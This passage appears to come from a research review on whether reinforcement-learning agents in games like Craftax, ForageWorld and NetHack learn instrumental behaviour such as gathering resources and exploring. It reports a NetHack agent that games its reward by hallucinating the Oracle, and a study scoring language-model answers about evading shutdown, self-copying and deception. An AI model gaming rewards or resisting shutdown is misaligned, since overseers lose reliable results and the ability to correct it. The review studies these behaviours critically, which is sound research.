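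A more basic problem is that counting only effects on the inventory partly determines the result. Ji, Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with a simulated robot ant that shared an arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball, the first policy took the ant to the middle of the arena, where it had room to go in any direction. When they measured it only over the ball's two coordinates, the first policy took the ant to the ball. In each case, the ant went where it could control what was being measured. If the researchers had measured empowerment in Craftax-Classic over the player's position on the map, the agents might have sought open ground much more than wood.

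This choice might also partly explain the house. Placing a table or a sapling uses up materials, which changes the inventory and makes a skill easier to identify. An agent could therefore surround itself with tables both because they keep zombies out and because placing them is a recognisable way to use wood.

Some of the crafting also seems to come from how the agents were trained. For the first 30 percent of training, the skill policy's reward took a form that encourages exploration. The researchers then gradually shifted it towards a proper estimate of empowerment, which they used alone for the last 20 percent. Agents trained on the proper estimate throughout learned far fewer achievements. Those that kept the exploratory form throughout reached more than nine, although their value functions no longer gave a valid estimate of empowerment. So more achievements do not simply reflect a stronger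 pursuit of empowerment.

### A goal that didn't lead to crafting

Ji, Lin and colleagues compared these agents with agents trained on a pure survival reward, which gives 1 point for every step the player stays alive. This is the most useful comparison in the paper for our question, because the survival reward is not based on the inventory. The survival-trained agents mostly used survival skills and did not do the more complex crafting.

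A strong version of convergence would predict more gathering. A very good player who cared only about survival would probably want some tools, since swords help in a fight and stone can close off a cave. Perhaps the agent could do well enough by eating, drinking and avoiding monsters, so gathering more would have wasted time. Or it may never have learned what tools were good for, since it would have had to make several before they improved its chances.

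Hafner's agent, which did learn to wall itself in, suggests that the second explanation is at least possible. The agent had already been rewarded, under the standard reward, for collecting wood, making a pickaxe, collecting stone and placing a stone, so it had the skills to build a shelter by the time one became useful. Rewarding early steps can therefore teach an agent skills that it later uses for protection, while an agent rewarded only for staying alive may never learn them.

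An experimenter could test this by taking agents that already know how to make tools and continuing their training on survival alone. If they kept making tools that helped them live longer, the agents trained only on survival from the start probably hadn't learned how to make them. If they gradually stopped, tools probably didn't help survival enough to justify the effort of making them.

### Minecraft and inherited habits

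Minecraft has richer crafting than Crafter, but its results are often harder to interpret because many experiments reward the steps on the way to a goal. For example, the swarm agents described earlier earned points for their first logs, so they may have gathered wood just for those points.

Agents may also gather resources because they were first trained to copy people. Minecraft is so large that an agent exploring from scratch rarely obtains the more advanced tools, so researchers often start with a network that has learned to imitate human players. People usually chop trees in the first few minutes of a game, whatever they plan to do next. A network that copies them will tend to do the same, and it may continue when researchers train it on a new goal. Gathering would then appear under many goals even though none of those goals taught it.

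The simplest check is to count how much wood the agent collects before and after training on each new goal, including some goals for which wood is useless. If the agent collects just as much wood when learning to swim across a lake as when learning to build a cabin, the habit probably came from the human recordings. If it collects more wood after training to build the cabin and less after training to swim, it has learned something about when wood is useful. Training has to continue long enough for the old habit to fade, because a few hours might change very little.

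Agents that have never seen a human play can also form habits. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tested whether a Craftax agent, a network with 5 million parameters, contained information about goals that an experimenter could alter. It found "goal-conditioned reflexes", some of which the experimenter could redirect towards other goals, but no long-horizon reasoning about goals that could be redirected in the same way. Retargetability here is a property of the trained network, unlike in Turner and Tadepalli's theorems, where it is a property of the process that produces the network.

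A reflex of this kind might make an agent strike any tree in front of it whenever some internal signal for wood is active. Training would have favoured the reflex because wood leads to a table and a table to a pickaxe, so the agent would not have to work this out itself. As long as the rules stayed the same, its behaviour could look just like planning. If the rules changed so that tables required clay, an agent that could reason about its materials might switch to clay after a few failed attempts, while an agent with only the reflex would keep chopping trees until further training removed the habit.

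## Do agents learn ways of travelling and exploring that serve many goals?

Places, like wood, can be useful for many goals. A NetHack player who wants anything on a lower floor, whether a shop or the amulet, has to find the stairs down. An agent that learned to look for stairs on every new map would have learned an instrumental goal about travel rather than materials.

### Doorways, stairs and other bottlenecks

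A bottleneck is a state that many routes through a world have in common. The idea comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which agents learn at several timescales, for example by treating "go to the door" as a single decision instead of a string of steps. One common measure of how far a state s is a bottleneck is its betweenness. For each pair of a starting state and a goal state, we work out

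number of shortest routes that pass through s ÷ number of all shortest routes

and then average the result over all the pairs.

Suppose two rooms are each three cells by three, and a single doorway cell joins the middles of their facing walls. Of the 153 pairs of cells that don't include the doorway, 81 have one cell in each room. Every route between the cells in those pairs crosses the doorway, so its betweenness is 81/153, or about 53 percent. The cells on either side of the doorway have a slightly higher betweenness, about 56 percent, because they also lie on some routes within their own room. A corner far from the doorway has a betweenness of 0.9 percent.

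High betweenness doesn't guarantee high POWER. A long corridor that is the only link between two halves of a maze has high betweenness along its whole length, but it gives a short-sighted agent fewer options than a junction does.

The score also depends on which goals we count. The doorway would be useless if every goal were in the starting room. If goals were spread evenly over Craftax's nine floors, an agent would have to go down the first ladder to reach eight ninths of them, although how often it gets down that ladder depends largely on its training.

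*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains why such places make good subgoals. An agent can usually reach a subgoal sooner than its final goal, and it can reuse the skill of getting there for other tasks. Committing to a subgoal also makes it travel in a consistent direction, whereas an agent that picks each step at random tends to wander around its starting point. But a badly chosen subgoal can slow learning, and a fixed skill for opening doors may fail on a door that sticks. Finding good subgoals also takes computation and experience, so it is worthwhile only if the agent reuses them often enough.

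### Agents in unfamiliar worlds

As with gathering wood, an agent's behavior on an unfamiliar map is better evidence of a general skill than its behavior on a map it knows.

DeepMind's XLand experiment of 2021 was an early large test of this. The agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 three-dimensional worlds, then played games they had never seen, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. When they didn't know what to do, they often moved about and rearranged objects until they reached a rewarding state. Some used objects as ramps to reach higher ground. Because these habits appeared under many different goals, they are better evidence of convergence than the habits of an agent with a single goal. However, DeepMind illustrated them mostly with individual episodes and didn't test whether each habit disappeared when it stopped being useful.

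Avalon, a set of survival worlds that the company Generally Intelligent released in 2022, has 20 tasks, such as climbing, hunting and navigating, which all use the same reward function. Only the world changes, so the agent may have to climb to reach food in one task and cross a gap in another. Standard agents made progress on most of the tasks but remained far behind people. Because the goal is always the same, Avalon can be used to test whether agents learn many ways of travelling to achieve it, but not whether agents learn the same way of travelling for different goals.

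In 2023, DeepMind followed XLand with agents that had several attempts at each unfamiliar task. The agents explored in the early attempts and applied their discoveries in the later ones. Other researchers have since built XLand-MiniGrid, a much faster two-dimensional environment based on XLand. The most detailed study of how trained agents travel uses an extension of Craftax.

### Learning to forage

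*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a simulated world for studying agents the way biologists study foraging animals. Each arena is a new grid of 96 by 96 cells. The agent starts in the centre and sees an area of 9 by 11 cells, about 1 percent of the whole. Cows live in scattered patches, which run out as the agent eats and refill slowly. Lakes never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they can see it. When the agent dies, it starts again in a different arena.

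The reward at each step is

0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where "sign" is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. With all four levels above 5, the agent earns 0.5 per step. If only its food falls below 5, it earns 0.3. Raising food from 6 to 9 adds nothing at once, although it gives the agent longer before it has to eat again. Nothing in the formula rewards moving, seeing new ground or finding a patch.

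The agents trained for 3 billion steps with PPO and a recurrent network, which let them remember information from earlier steps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues then froze the networks and watched the agents in arenas they had never seen. The agents first walked in loops that started and ended near the centre, each in a new direction and reaching further out than the last. Once they had covered much of the arena, they mostly walked straight between known food patches, though they still explored a little. They ate about once every 95 steps and slept 26 percent of the time.

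This is good evidence of learned use. The agents explored each new arena because exploring helped them find food, and they had learned a method of searching rather than a particular route. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they hadn't expected such a structured strategy, since the agents had no incentive to explore except to survive. But that incentive was strong, because an agent that stayed beside one patch would eventually have eaten all the cows there.

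The agents began searching this way only after roughly 20,000 rounds of training, or 1.3 billion steps. Until then, they stayed near the centre for long periods. They then abruptly began to travel further, balance food against water better, and make tools much more often. By contrast, the survival-trained agents of Ji, Lin and colleagues did little complex crafting in Craftax-Classic. In ForageWorld, a pickaxe lets the agent clear stone out of its way, which may have made tools more useful to an agent that had to travel, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues didn't test this by making pickaxes useless.

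The researchers recorded what each agent had experienced at every patch and fitted a statistical model to 7,978 observations to find out how agents chose between patches. Agents tended to return to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and to avoid those where they had met predators. They also favoured patches where they had eaten less often, perhaps because more food was left. These preferences suggest the agents remembered more than the location of the nearest cow, but the model accounted for only a modest part of the variation in their choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.12).

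*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and Mathewson, 2022) describes an earlier and simpler experiment in which the best strategy was known. Trained agents adjusted how long they stayed at a patch, and their behaviour was close to optimal once the researchers accounted for discounting. Travel delays reward, so an agent that discounts future reward heavily may be acting optimally when it stays at a poor patch longer than one that discounts less.

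### Were the foragers planning?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that their agents planned ahead. They trained a linear decoder to predict an agent's future position from the 512 numbers that made up its memory at one moment. They fitted the decoder to the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. It predicted positions better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they take as a sign that the network already contained information about where the agent was going.

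An agent could produce this result without planning. If it is asleep or halfway round a habitual loop, its future position is predictable. Its current position also limits where it can be in 50 steps. Training helped these agents track their current position, because it required them to predict that position relative to the centre.

When the researchers removed that requirement, the decoder did no better than chance. The agents still moved in much the same way, though they earned less reward in large arenas. The small effect on movement in the original experiment is hard to reconcile with the 2026 article's claim that the position objective induces complex, animal-like behaviour. The looping search and the return to food patches are therefore much better established than the planning. As Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge, an agent walking towards food could be planning a route, deciding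 from moment to moment, or following a simple rule. An experimenter could learn more by blocking a familiar route halfway through an episode and checking whether the agent immediately takes a sensible detour.

Even if they did plan, all the agents in ForageWorld had the same goal. Testing for convergence would require training some agents to find water, others to find a rare mineral and others to avoid predators, then checking whether they all learned the looping search.

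### Exploring with no task

Agents can also learn to travel when they are rewarded only for exploring. One example is C-TeC, the method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* that unlocked more achievements in Craftax-Classic than rival methods. It trains two networks to represent the agent's present and later situations as points in a space, placing situations close together if one tends to follow the other. The agent earns reward for being in situations that are far from those that follow them, which means the future there is hard to predict.

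This led agents to travel widely in mazes. A simulated four-legged robot visited about 2,500 different positions in a large maze during 500 million steps, compared with about 850 for an older method based on a learned model of the world. A simulated humanoid learned to avoid the bottleneck in a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which no agent trained with the other exploration methods learned to do. The agent also covered every cell of a 256 by 256 grid built in XLand-MiniGrid, even though part of the grid showed random colours, which can trap agents that look for novelty.

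The Craftax-Classic result is weaker evidence about long journeys. The agents trained for a billion steps, like those of Ji, Lin and colleagues, but their exploration reward covered only a very short stretch of the future. The researchers sampled the future with a discount of 0.3, which puts about 97 percent of the weight on the first three time steps. The agent's own discount factor was 0.99, so it still learned to value later exploration rewards, but each reward mostly reflected what would happen almost immediately. The result is also measured in achievements, which don't show how far the agents walked or whether they sought out particular places.

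A small example in the same paper comes closer to showing a preference for bottlenecks. The agent moves down a branching tree and can go left, go right or stay. At a fork just below the root, attempts to move on succeed only 10 percent of the time. After 20,000 episodes, the C-TeC agent preferred to wait at this fork, from which it could reach several futures, while an agent trained with another method went on to the deepest part of the tree. But the C-TeC agent was rewarded for unpredictable futures, so the example doesn't show a general preference for keeping options open.

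People are a useful comparison because they explore without anyone setting them a reward. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let children and adults play a slightly simplified Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did but saw no score and weren't told about any objectives. The researchers analysed the play of 26 children, whose average age was 9.4, and 24 adults. They also trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. One reward encouraged visiting diverse states, another encouraged moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones, and the third was much like Crafter's standard reward.

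Adults did better than the curiosity-driven agents on every measure, including the share of the map they visited per episode. The agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions to reach similar performance. The agents with the standard reward roughly matched adults on the average number of achievements per episode, which is close to what that reward measures. Most of the people had played video games, and more than half had played Minecraft, so they started with an idea of what trees and caves might be useful for. The gap therefore reflects prior knowledge as well as better ways of exploring.

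Lidayan and colleagues then found that people who unlocked more achievements tended to have visited more diverse states and to have had higher empowerment. The researchers left movement out of the empowerment calculation and counted only attempts to affect the world, so the result isn't about travel. They also added up empowerment over all the states a player had experienced. A player who unlocks more achievements meets more kinds of state and has more to add up, which would produce some correlation even if no player sought power.

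### NetHack agents that stayed near the entrance

In NetHack, almost everything a player could want lies below the first floor, but a 2021 contest produced agents that stayed on the first floor. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the 631 programs and trained agents submitted came close to winning the game, so the organisers had to rank them by median score. Players score points by killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper, so a higher score usually, but not always, means more progress. The best entry had a median of 5,300 points, while people who win the game average about 7 million.

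Several entries deliberately kept their characters on the top levels. Two of the neural entries, including the best one, seem to have stayed on the first level except when a character fell through a hole or teleported by accident. The rules help explain why, because teams competed on median score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak character earns 1,000 points by staying upstairs. If it goes down, it has a 40 percent chance of 5,000 points and a 60 percent chance of dying with 300. Going down has the higher average, 2,180 points, but its median is only 300, so the team should keep the character upstairs.

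Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising AI behaviour, that many high-scoring agents in the contest learned to "camp" on early levels. That claim goes further than the original evidence. The best neural entry used a trained network only for fighting, and hand-written rules controlled everything else, including exploration, so people probably decided that it should stay on early levels. The other entry may have learned the habit in training, but a record of the levels it visited can't show whether it did.

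The winner, a hand-written program called AutoAscend, also stayed on the first level, but only until its character reached experience level 8, and then it descended quickly (*Playing NetHack with LLMs*, 2024). Waiting near the entrance can therefore be a sensible way to gain strength for almost any goal further down, but a character that never leaves doesn't use that strength to reach anything below. AutoAscend's strategy reflects its programmers' view that waiting was useful, so it isn't evidence that agents learn to wait.

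Staying put has drawbacks even for a player who cares only about score. Hambro and colleagues think it contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that doesn't explore soon runs out of food. A better player would probably go looking for more. Agents in ForageWorld learned to do that, but they had hundreds of thousands of episodes to learn in, and hunger reduced their reward long before it killed them.

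Score remained a problem after the contest. *MaestroMotif* (2024) cites later work showing that a player can reach very high scores by killing weak monsters on the early levels. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore reports a separate measure of progress alongside the score. Researchers could also reward exploration directly. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software used in the contest, includes a task called Scout that gives 1 point for every newly uncovered tile of the dungeon. This gives agents a reason to explore and descend, but it makes travel the assigned goal. For agents to learn travel as a means to another goal, they need a task that doesn't reward movement itself but offers rewards they can't get without moving.

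That condition is easy to get wrong. In another of the environment's tasks, the agent must stand next to the Oracle, a character found somewhere on levels five to nine. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that succeeded 40 percent of the time, which no earlier agent had done. It stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and ate it, which made its character hallucinate, so that nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. When one eventually looked like the Oracle, the software counted the task as complete. Because the agent could earn the reward without reaching the Oracle, it learned to hunt for mold rather than descend.

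## How does the answer depend on how well the agent is trained?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that an agent has already tried. A NetHack agent that never goes downstairs gets no evidence that stairs are useful, even if many of its goals are on lower levels. When a means leads to reward only after many other steps, the agent has to complete those steps to get evidence that the means is useful. What an agent learns about wood or stairs therefore depends heavily on how good it already is at the other steps.

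### Why agents learn long chains late

Suppose a Crafter agent gets a reward only for owning a stone pickaxe. It has to complete five steps: collect wood, place a table, make a wood pickaxe, dig stone and make the stone pickaxe. An untrained agent acts almost at random. It sometimes collects wood, but training doesn't favour chopping trees over walking in circles unless a stone pickaxe follows. When the agent happens to complete all five steps in one episode, the algorithm makes all the actions in that episode more likely, including useless ones such as a detour round a lake. Over many successes, training reinforces the useful actions, which occur in every success, more than detours, which are just as common in failures.

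If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability p⁵.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for all five | Average episodes per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 30% | 0.24% | 412 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 32 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 6 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 1.05 |

If the agent succeeds at each step 10 percent of the time, it would probably learn nothing about wood from a few thousand episodes. When its success rate on each step rises from 50 to 90 percent, its overall success rate rises nineteenfold, so steady progress on each step can look like a sudden breakthrough.

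The agent's skill also changes how valuable wood is to it. After collecting wood, the agent still has four steps to complete. If it succeeds at each step 50 percent of the time, it completes all four 6 percent of the time, but a 90 percent success rate per step raises this to 66 percent. If the pickaxe is worth 1 point and the time and danger of collecting wood take away 0.1 points, collecting wood is worthwhile only for an agent that succeeds at each remaining step more than about 56 percent of the time. A weaker agent should ignore the trees, even though the rules and the goal are the same.

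Actions are also harder to reinforce when the reward comes much later. With the PPO settings in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, the direct credit for an unexpected reward shrinks by a factor of 0.99 × 0.8 for each step back, so an action 20 steps earlier receives less than 1 percent of it. The value network allows credit to reach earlier actions. Once it has learned to predict reward for an agent that has wood and stone and is next to a table, reaching that state counts as better than expected, and the actions that led there receive credit. In a longer chain, this process must repeat more times before chopping the first tree gets any credit.

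The same paper lists one agent's success rates throughout its training in Craftax-Classic. Each stage of the game depends on the one before it, so dividing a stage's success rate by the previous stage's rate gives how often the agent completed that stage once it had completed the previous one.

| Step | 1 million steps of training | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
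| Wood to wood pickaxe | 20% | 85% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Wood pickaxe to stone | 9% | 91% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Stone to stone pickaxe | 0% | 27% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Stone pickaxe to iron | – | 4% | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| Iron to iron pickaxe | – | 0% | 46% | 80% | 98% |
| Iron pickaxe to diamond | – | – | 2% | 20% | 32% |

The agent mostly learned the steps in order, even though it earned a point for each of them. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would have had no intermediate rewards to learn from. After 100 billion training steps, the last figure reached 44 percent, but the percentages at that stage are consistent with a sample of only about 36 episodes, so the late improvement is uncertain.

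A short chain can also take a long time to complete. After a million training steps, this agent earned a point for collecting a sapling in 94 percent of episodes and another for planting one in 85 percent. But Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues note in *SCALAR* (2026) that a plant takes about 600 time steps to ripen, and the agent has to stay alive in the meantime. After 100 million training steps it still wasn't eating any plants, and after a billion it ate one in only 3 percent of episodes.

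Researchers often deal with long chains by rewarding the agent along the way. *CODE-SHARP* does this with skills that a language model writes as small programs, each listing the skills it depends on. After 100 million steps in Craftax-Classic, its agents made iron tools in over 94 percent of episodes and found diamonds in 16 percent. Agents trained with OMNI, an earlier method that gives a reward only for completing the whole sequence, learned to make stone tools reliably but not iron ones. The methods differ in other ways too, but the result is what we would expect from the calculation. However, rewarding every step makes our question harder to answer, because some of the most skilled agents then provide the weakest evidence of instrumental behaviour.

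### Learning from 512 goals at once

The goal-conditioned benchmark that Matthews and colleagues published in May 2026 avoids most of this problem, because an agent told to get a pickaxe earns nothing for wood in that episode. The benchmark has the 136 goals in Craftax-Classic and another 512 in full Craftax, which include holding up to 99 pieces of wood, getting diamond armour and reaching the lowest dungeon levels. The agent practises only goals that it has already reached at least once, perhaps by accident. When it reaches a goal, it receives another and continues in the same world.

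Each algorithm trains a single agent on all the goals. The main comparison is between learning about one goal at a time and learning about all of them at once. PPO and another standard algorithm, PQN, update the agent only for the goal it was pursuing. If it fails to find a diamond but picks up coal, it learns nothing about how to get coal. LEO learns about every goal from each step. Dual LEO combines LEO with an ordinary goal-conditioned network, which focuses on the current goal and gets rough guidance from LEO.

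With 136 goals in the simpler game, PPO did almost as well as the best method. With 512 goals in the full game, PPO and PQN did poorly, and the version of Dual LEO built on PPO did far better. The agent failed to reach its goal in most episodes of the full game, so the standard algorithms had few successes to reinforce. For example, PQN alone never learned the goal of holding one piece of coal. In Dual LEO, the LEO network learned early on a poor way of getting coal, which produced enough successes for the other network to learn a good one.

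Training on more goals can also make a particular goal easier to learn. When Matthews and colleagues trained PPO on random subsets of the 512 goals, the agent's average success fell as the subset grew, but its success at making a stone pickaxe tended to rise. They suggest that a small subset may lack "stepping stone" goals, which lead the agent to explore. This is some evidence that practice at one goal gives the agent the means to achieve another, although many of the stepping stones are themselves goals to hold wood or stone.

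Matthews and colleagues list every goal's success rate only for the version of Dual LEO built on PQN, which was not their best method. The rates below are averages over five runs of a billion steps each.

| Goal | Craftax-Classic | Full Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Stand beside a cow | 100% | 99% |
| Own a wood pickaxe | 100% | 98% |
| Own a stone pickaxe | 91% | 87% |
| Own an iron pickaxe | 0% | 0% |
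| Hold 1 piece of coal | 98% | 57% |
| Hold 9 pieces of wood | 98% | 90% |
| Hold 10 to 14 pieces of wood | – | 90% |
| Hold 15 to 19 pieces of wood | – | 7% |
| Hold 20 or more pieces of wood | – | 0% |
| Stand beside a ladder leading down | – | 16% |
| Reach the first dungeon level | – | 20% |
| Reach the second dungeon level | – | 0% |

The agent's near-perfect scores for wood pickaxes show that it gathered what it needed when a goal required it. Ladders are useful for many more of the 512 goals, since most of the game lies below the first ladder, but the agent reached a ladder only about one time in six. It never got past the first dungeon level, so the deeper goals couldn't reinforce its use of ladders. Even when something is useful for hundreds of goals, an agent can end up learning about it from only a few of them.

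The steep drop after 14 pieces of wood is evidence against large-scale hoarding. LEO learns from any stock the agent happens to hold, whatever its goal at the time. If the agent had often collected 20 or 30 pieces while pursuing other goals, the network would have had plenty of examples of how to do it. Its complete failure when the goal was to collect that many suggests that the agent very rarely did so. The agent could still have carried eight pieces when it needed four.

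We shouldn't expect this kind of training to teach hoarding anyway. The learning algorithm treats reaching a goal as the end of the episode, so the agent gets no credit for saving wood that may help with the next goal. POWER, by contrast, measures how well placed an agent is before it knows its goal. To test whether agents learn to prepare for unknown goals, an experimenter could let credit carry over between goals and see whether the agent starts to keep a reserve.

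### How far down Craftax agents had come by 2026

Agents trained on Craftax's standard reward get further than that goal-conditioned agent. Zabounidis and colleagues trained six versions of PPO and PQN for a billion steps, and these entered the dungeon in 77 to 97 percent of episodes. None entered the Gnomish Mines, the next floor down. The player must kill eight orcs to unlock the ladder, and even the best version did so in 1.9 percent of episodes.

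Zabounidis and colleagues got further with their own method, SCALAR. A language model lists the skills that a goal requires, and the agent learns them one after another through reinforcement learning. If the agent has to start from the beginning each time, reaching the dungeon takes about 500 steps and leaves almost no training time for the orcs. SCALAR therefore saves the game where the new skill begins and usually restarts from there. Its agents entered the Mines in 9.1 percent of episodes.

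However, the SCALAR agents entered the dungeon in only 58 percent of episodes, fewer than any of the standard agents. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that SCALAR's curriculum covered only what the dungeon requires, so it left out fights with zombies and skeletons on the surface. The standard agents earned rewards for these fights, and the practice helped them survive underground.

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) used a language model to write easier versions of the game. One version starts the agent with three pieces of iron, three of coal and a table nearby, and a later version removes this help. After two billion steps, the agents entered the Mines in 32 percent of episodes, against 9 percent for the strongest rival method. They made iron armour in 47 percent of episodes, against 15 percent, and defeated a gnome warrior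 in 15 percent, which no rival managed. When the language model could set goals but not change the world, the agents scored only slightly better than the rivals, so naming a distant goal helped little unless the agent also started within reach of it.

Mitsides and colleagues call the armour an "instrumental milestone" and argue that better-equipped agents survive to go deeper. That is plausible, but making armour also earns its own reward, and rewards like this can distort behaviour. Mitsides and colleagues had to add a large bonus for completing each level's goal because agents otherwise pursued the easy rewards for collecting resources and eating. An observer could easily have thought those agents were collecting resources to help them reach a later goal.

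*Multi-Agent Craftax* (November 2025) reported that the best agent averaged 18 percent of the maximum reward. Mitsides and colleagues improved on a similar agent by 17 percent, and the same gain would raise the best agent's average to about 21 percent. *CODE-SHARP* discovered skills for the Sewers, one floor below the Mines, but it kept the agent's health above a minimum, so its results don't show that agents could survive there unaided. None of these papers reports progress on the five floors below the Sewers, where preparation ought to matter most.

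### A language model whose instrumental answers rose and fell

Language models provide a more detailed record of instrumental behaviour during training, although the record consists of what the models write. Alparslan and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released many checkpoints, or copies saved at different points in training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that people or other models preferred. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as those in mathematics and coding.

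The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 prompts, which cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and pretending to be aligned. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
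| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The rest of the rise is less certain because the peak at step 200 may be partly chance. The rate was 34.2 percent at step 175 and 38.2 percent at step 275. The later decline was steadier, with the rate falling at all seven checkpoints after step 275.

The p-values for the overall fall from 25.0 to 11.8 percent are 0.015 and 0.03 in the paper's abstract, but 0.009 and 0.02 in its text for the same two tests. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05. We can roughly check these values by counting the prompts whose answers changed category. Thirteen drew an instrumental answer only from the first checkpoint, and three only from the last. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time.

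The scoring is a bigger concern. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69 percent of responses on average, but on only 55 percent at the peak. Two judges who each labelled 46 percent of answers as instrumental at random would agree about half the time. Agreement rose to 88 percent for the final model, but this is partly because judges who rarely label answers as instrumental will agree on most of them. The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later checkpoints reasoned longer, more of their responses may have been cut off before proposing anything, which could have lowered the rate.

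The prompts also ask the model what it would do in imaginary situations. In one, the model is organising a climate conference and must say how it would handle influential sceptics, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. The model gains nothing by scheming in its answer and never has to carry out the plan, whereas a Craftax agent has to spend time gathering wood and can then use it.

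Increasing a model's size can also make it more capable. Alparslan and colleagues tested a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, at the first and last stages. Its rate of instrumental answers fell too over the full course of reinforcement learning, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, but was higher than the smaller model's at both stages. This comparison covers only one model family.

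The researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers in mathematics or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. They also suggest that the model may have kept such reasoning but become less likely to express it. The first explanation fits the mechanism in Craftax, where agents need wood for most rewards and training reinforces its use. If resisting shutdown never helps a model solve an equation, there is no reason to expect more training on equations to reinforce it.

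### Stronger, or only easier to see?

Competence makes convergence easier to see, because an agent that never gets iron can't show us what it would do with it. But competence also makes learned use stronger. The pickaxe calculation shows that a means can become clearly worthwhile as the agent gets better at the steps that follow. Until it is good enough at those steps, the agent has no hidden interest in wood that better measurements would reveal. Similarly, the foragers in ForageWorld abruptly began to travel further and make more tools after about 1.3 billion steps. Turner and Tadepalli's prediction that better algorithms will be more retargetable also fits this pattern.

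A more skilled agent may gather less beyond what its task requires. Suppose a table takes three pieces of wood, and an agent that can't find its way back to its table has to build another. An agent that gets lost half the time uses 4.5 pieces on average, while one that gets lost 5 percent of the time uses about 3.2. A skilled agent also needs a smaller reserve, because fewer things go wrong.

In SCALAR, a surplus disappeared with better information. A language model first estimated that an agent needed 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron before going after a diamond, and the agents gathered accordingly. After examining successful episodes, the language model lowered the requirements to 9, 5 and 1. Without this correction, the agents found a diamond in 67 percent of episodes instead of 88 percent, because gathering the extra materials used up training time. The surplus came from the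 language model's estimates, so it doesn't show that the agents had any tendency of their own to hoard.

The standard PPO agent in the same study seems to have carried little spare material. It found diamonds in 35 percent of episodes, but in only 5 percent when Zabounidis and colleagues raised the iron needed for an iron pickaxe from one piece to two. An agent that usually carried spare iron should have coped better. The PPO agent's success also fell to 3 percent when only the iron sword took more material to make, even though mining diamonds doesn't require a sword. The agent may have learned a fixed order of crafting and got stuck at the sword. Training can therefore make an agent good at using its materials under one set of rules without teaching it to adapt when those rules change.

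None of these game experiments shows agents gathering a larger surplus as they become more skilled. Skill also didn't reliably lead to self-preservation. The agent that often walked into lava had trained for ten billion steps.

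## How does the answer depend on what the agent can see?

An agent may also ignore something useful because it can't see it. In Craftax, the player sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it, as Matthews and colleagues explain. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) notes that the observation of an unlit cell leaves out any block, item or creature there, so the player could walk past a ladder in a dark corner without noticing it. Progress through the game's nine floors therefore depends partly on remembering useful locations and returning to them, as *GlyphBench* (2026) points out.

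### Beliefs and states that look alike

*What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) defines a partially observable Markov decision process as an MDP in which the agent can't tell certain states apart. For example, two tunnels may look the same although only one leads to iron. An ideal agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world could be in, and updates it after every observation. Trained agents with recurrent networks usually have a rougher version of this belief, because training determines what their memory records.

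An agent with no memory has to treat states that look identical the same way. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with three states, two of which look identical. To reach the third, the agent must take one action in the first state and a different one in the second. If it always responds to the same observation with the same action, it never gets there. An agent that acts at random gets there eventually, and so does one that remembers its last action and alternates between the two.

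An agent may not learn to seek a resource if it can't tell where the resource is. In a made-up example, one cave in five contains iron, and all caves look the same from outside. Entering a cave with iron gains the agent 1 point on average, and entering any other cave loses it 0.5 points. The average is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.2 points, so training will teach the agent to avoid every cave. If the agent could recognise the caves with iron, it would learn to enter those and skip the rest, even though iron would be no more useful to it.

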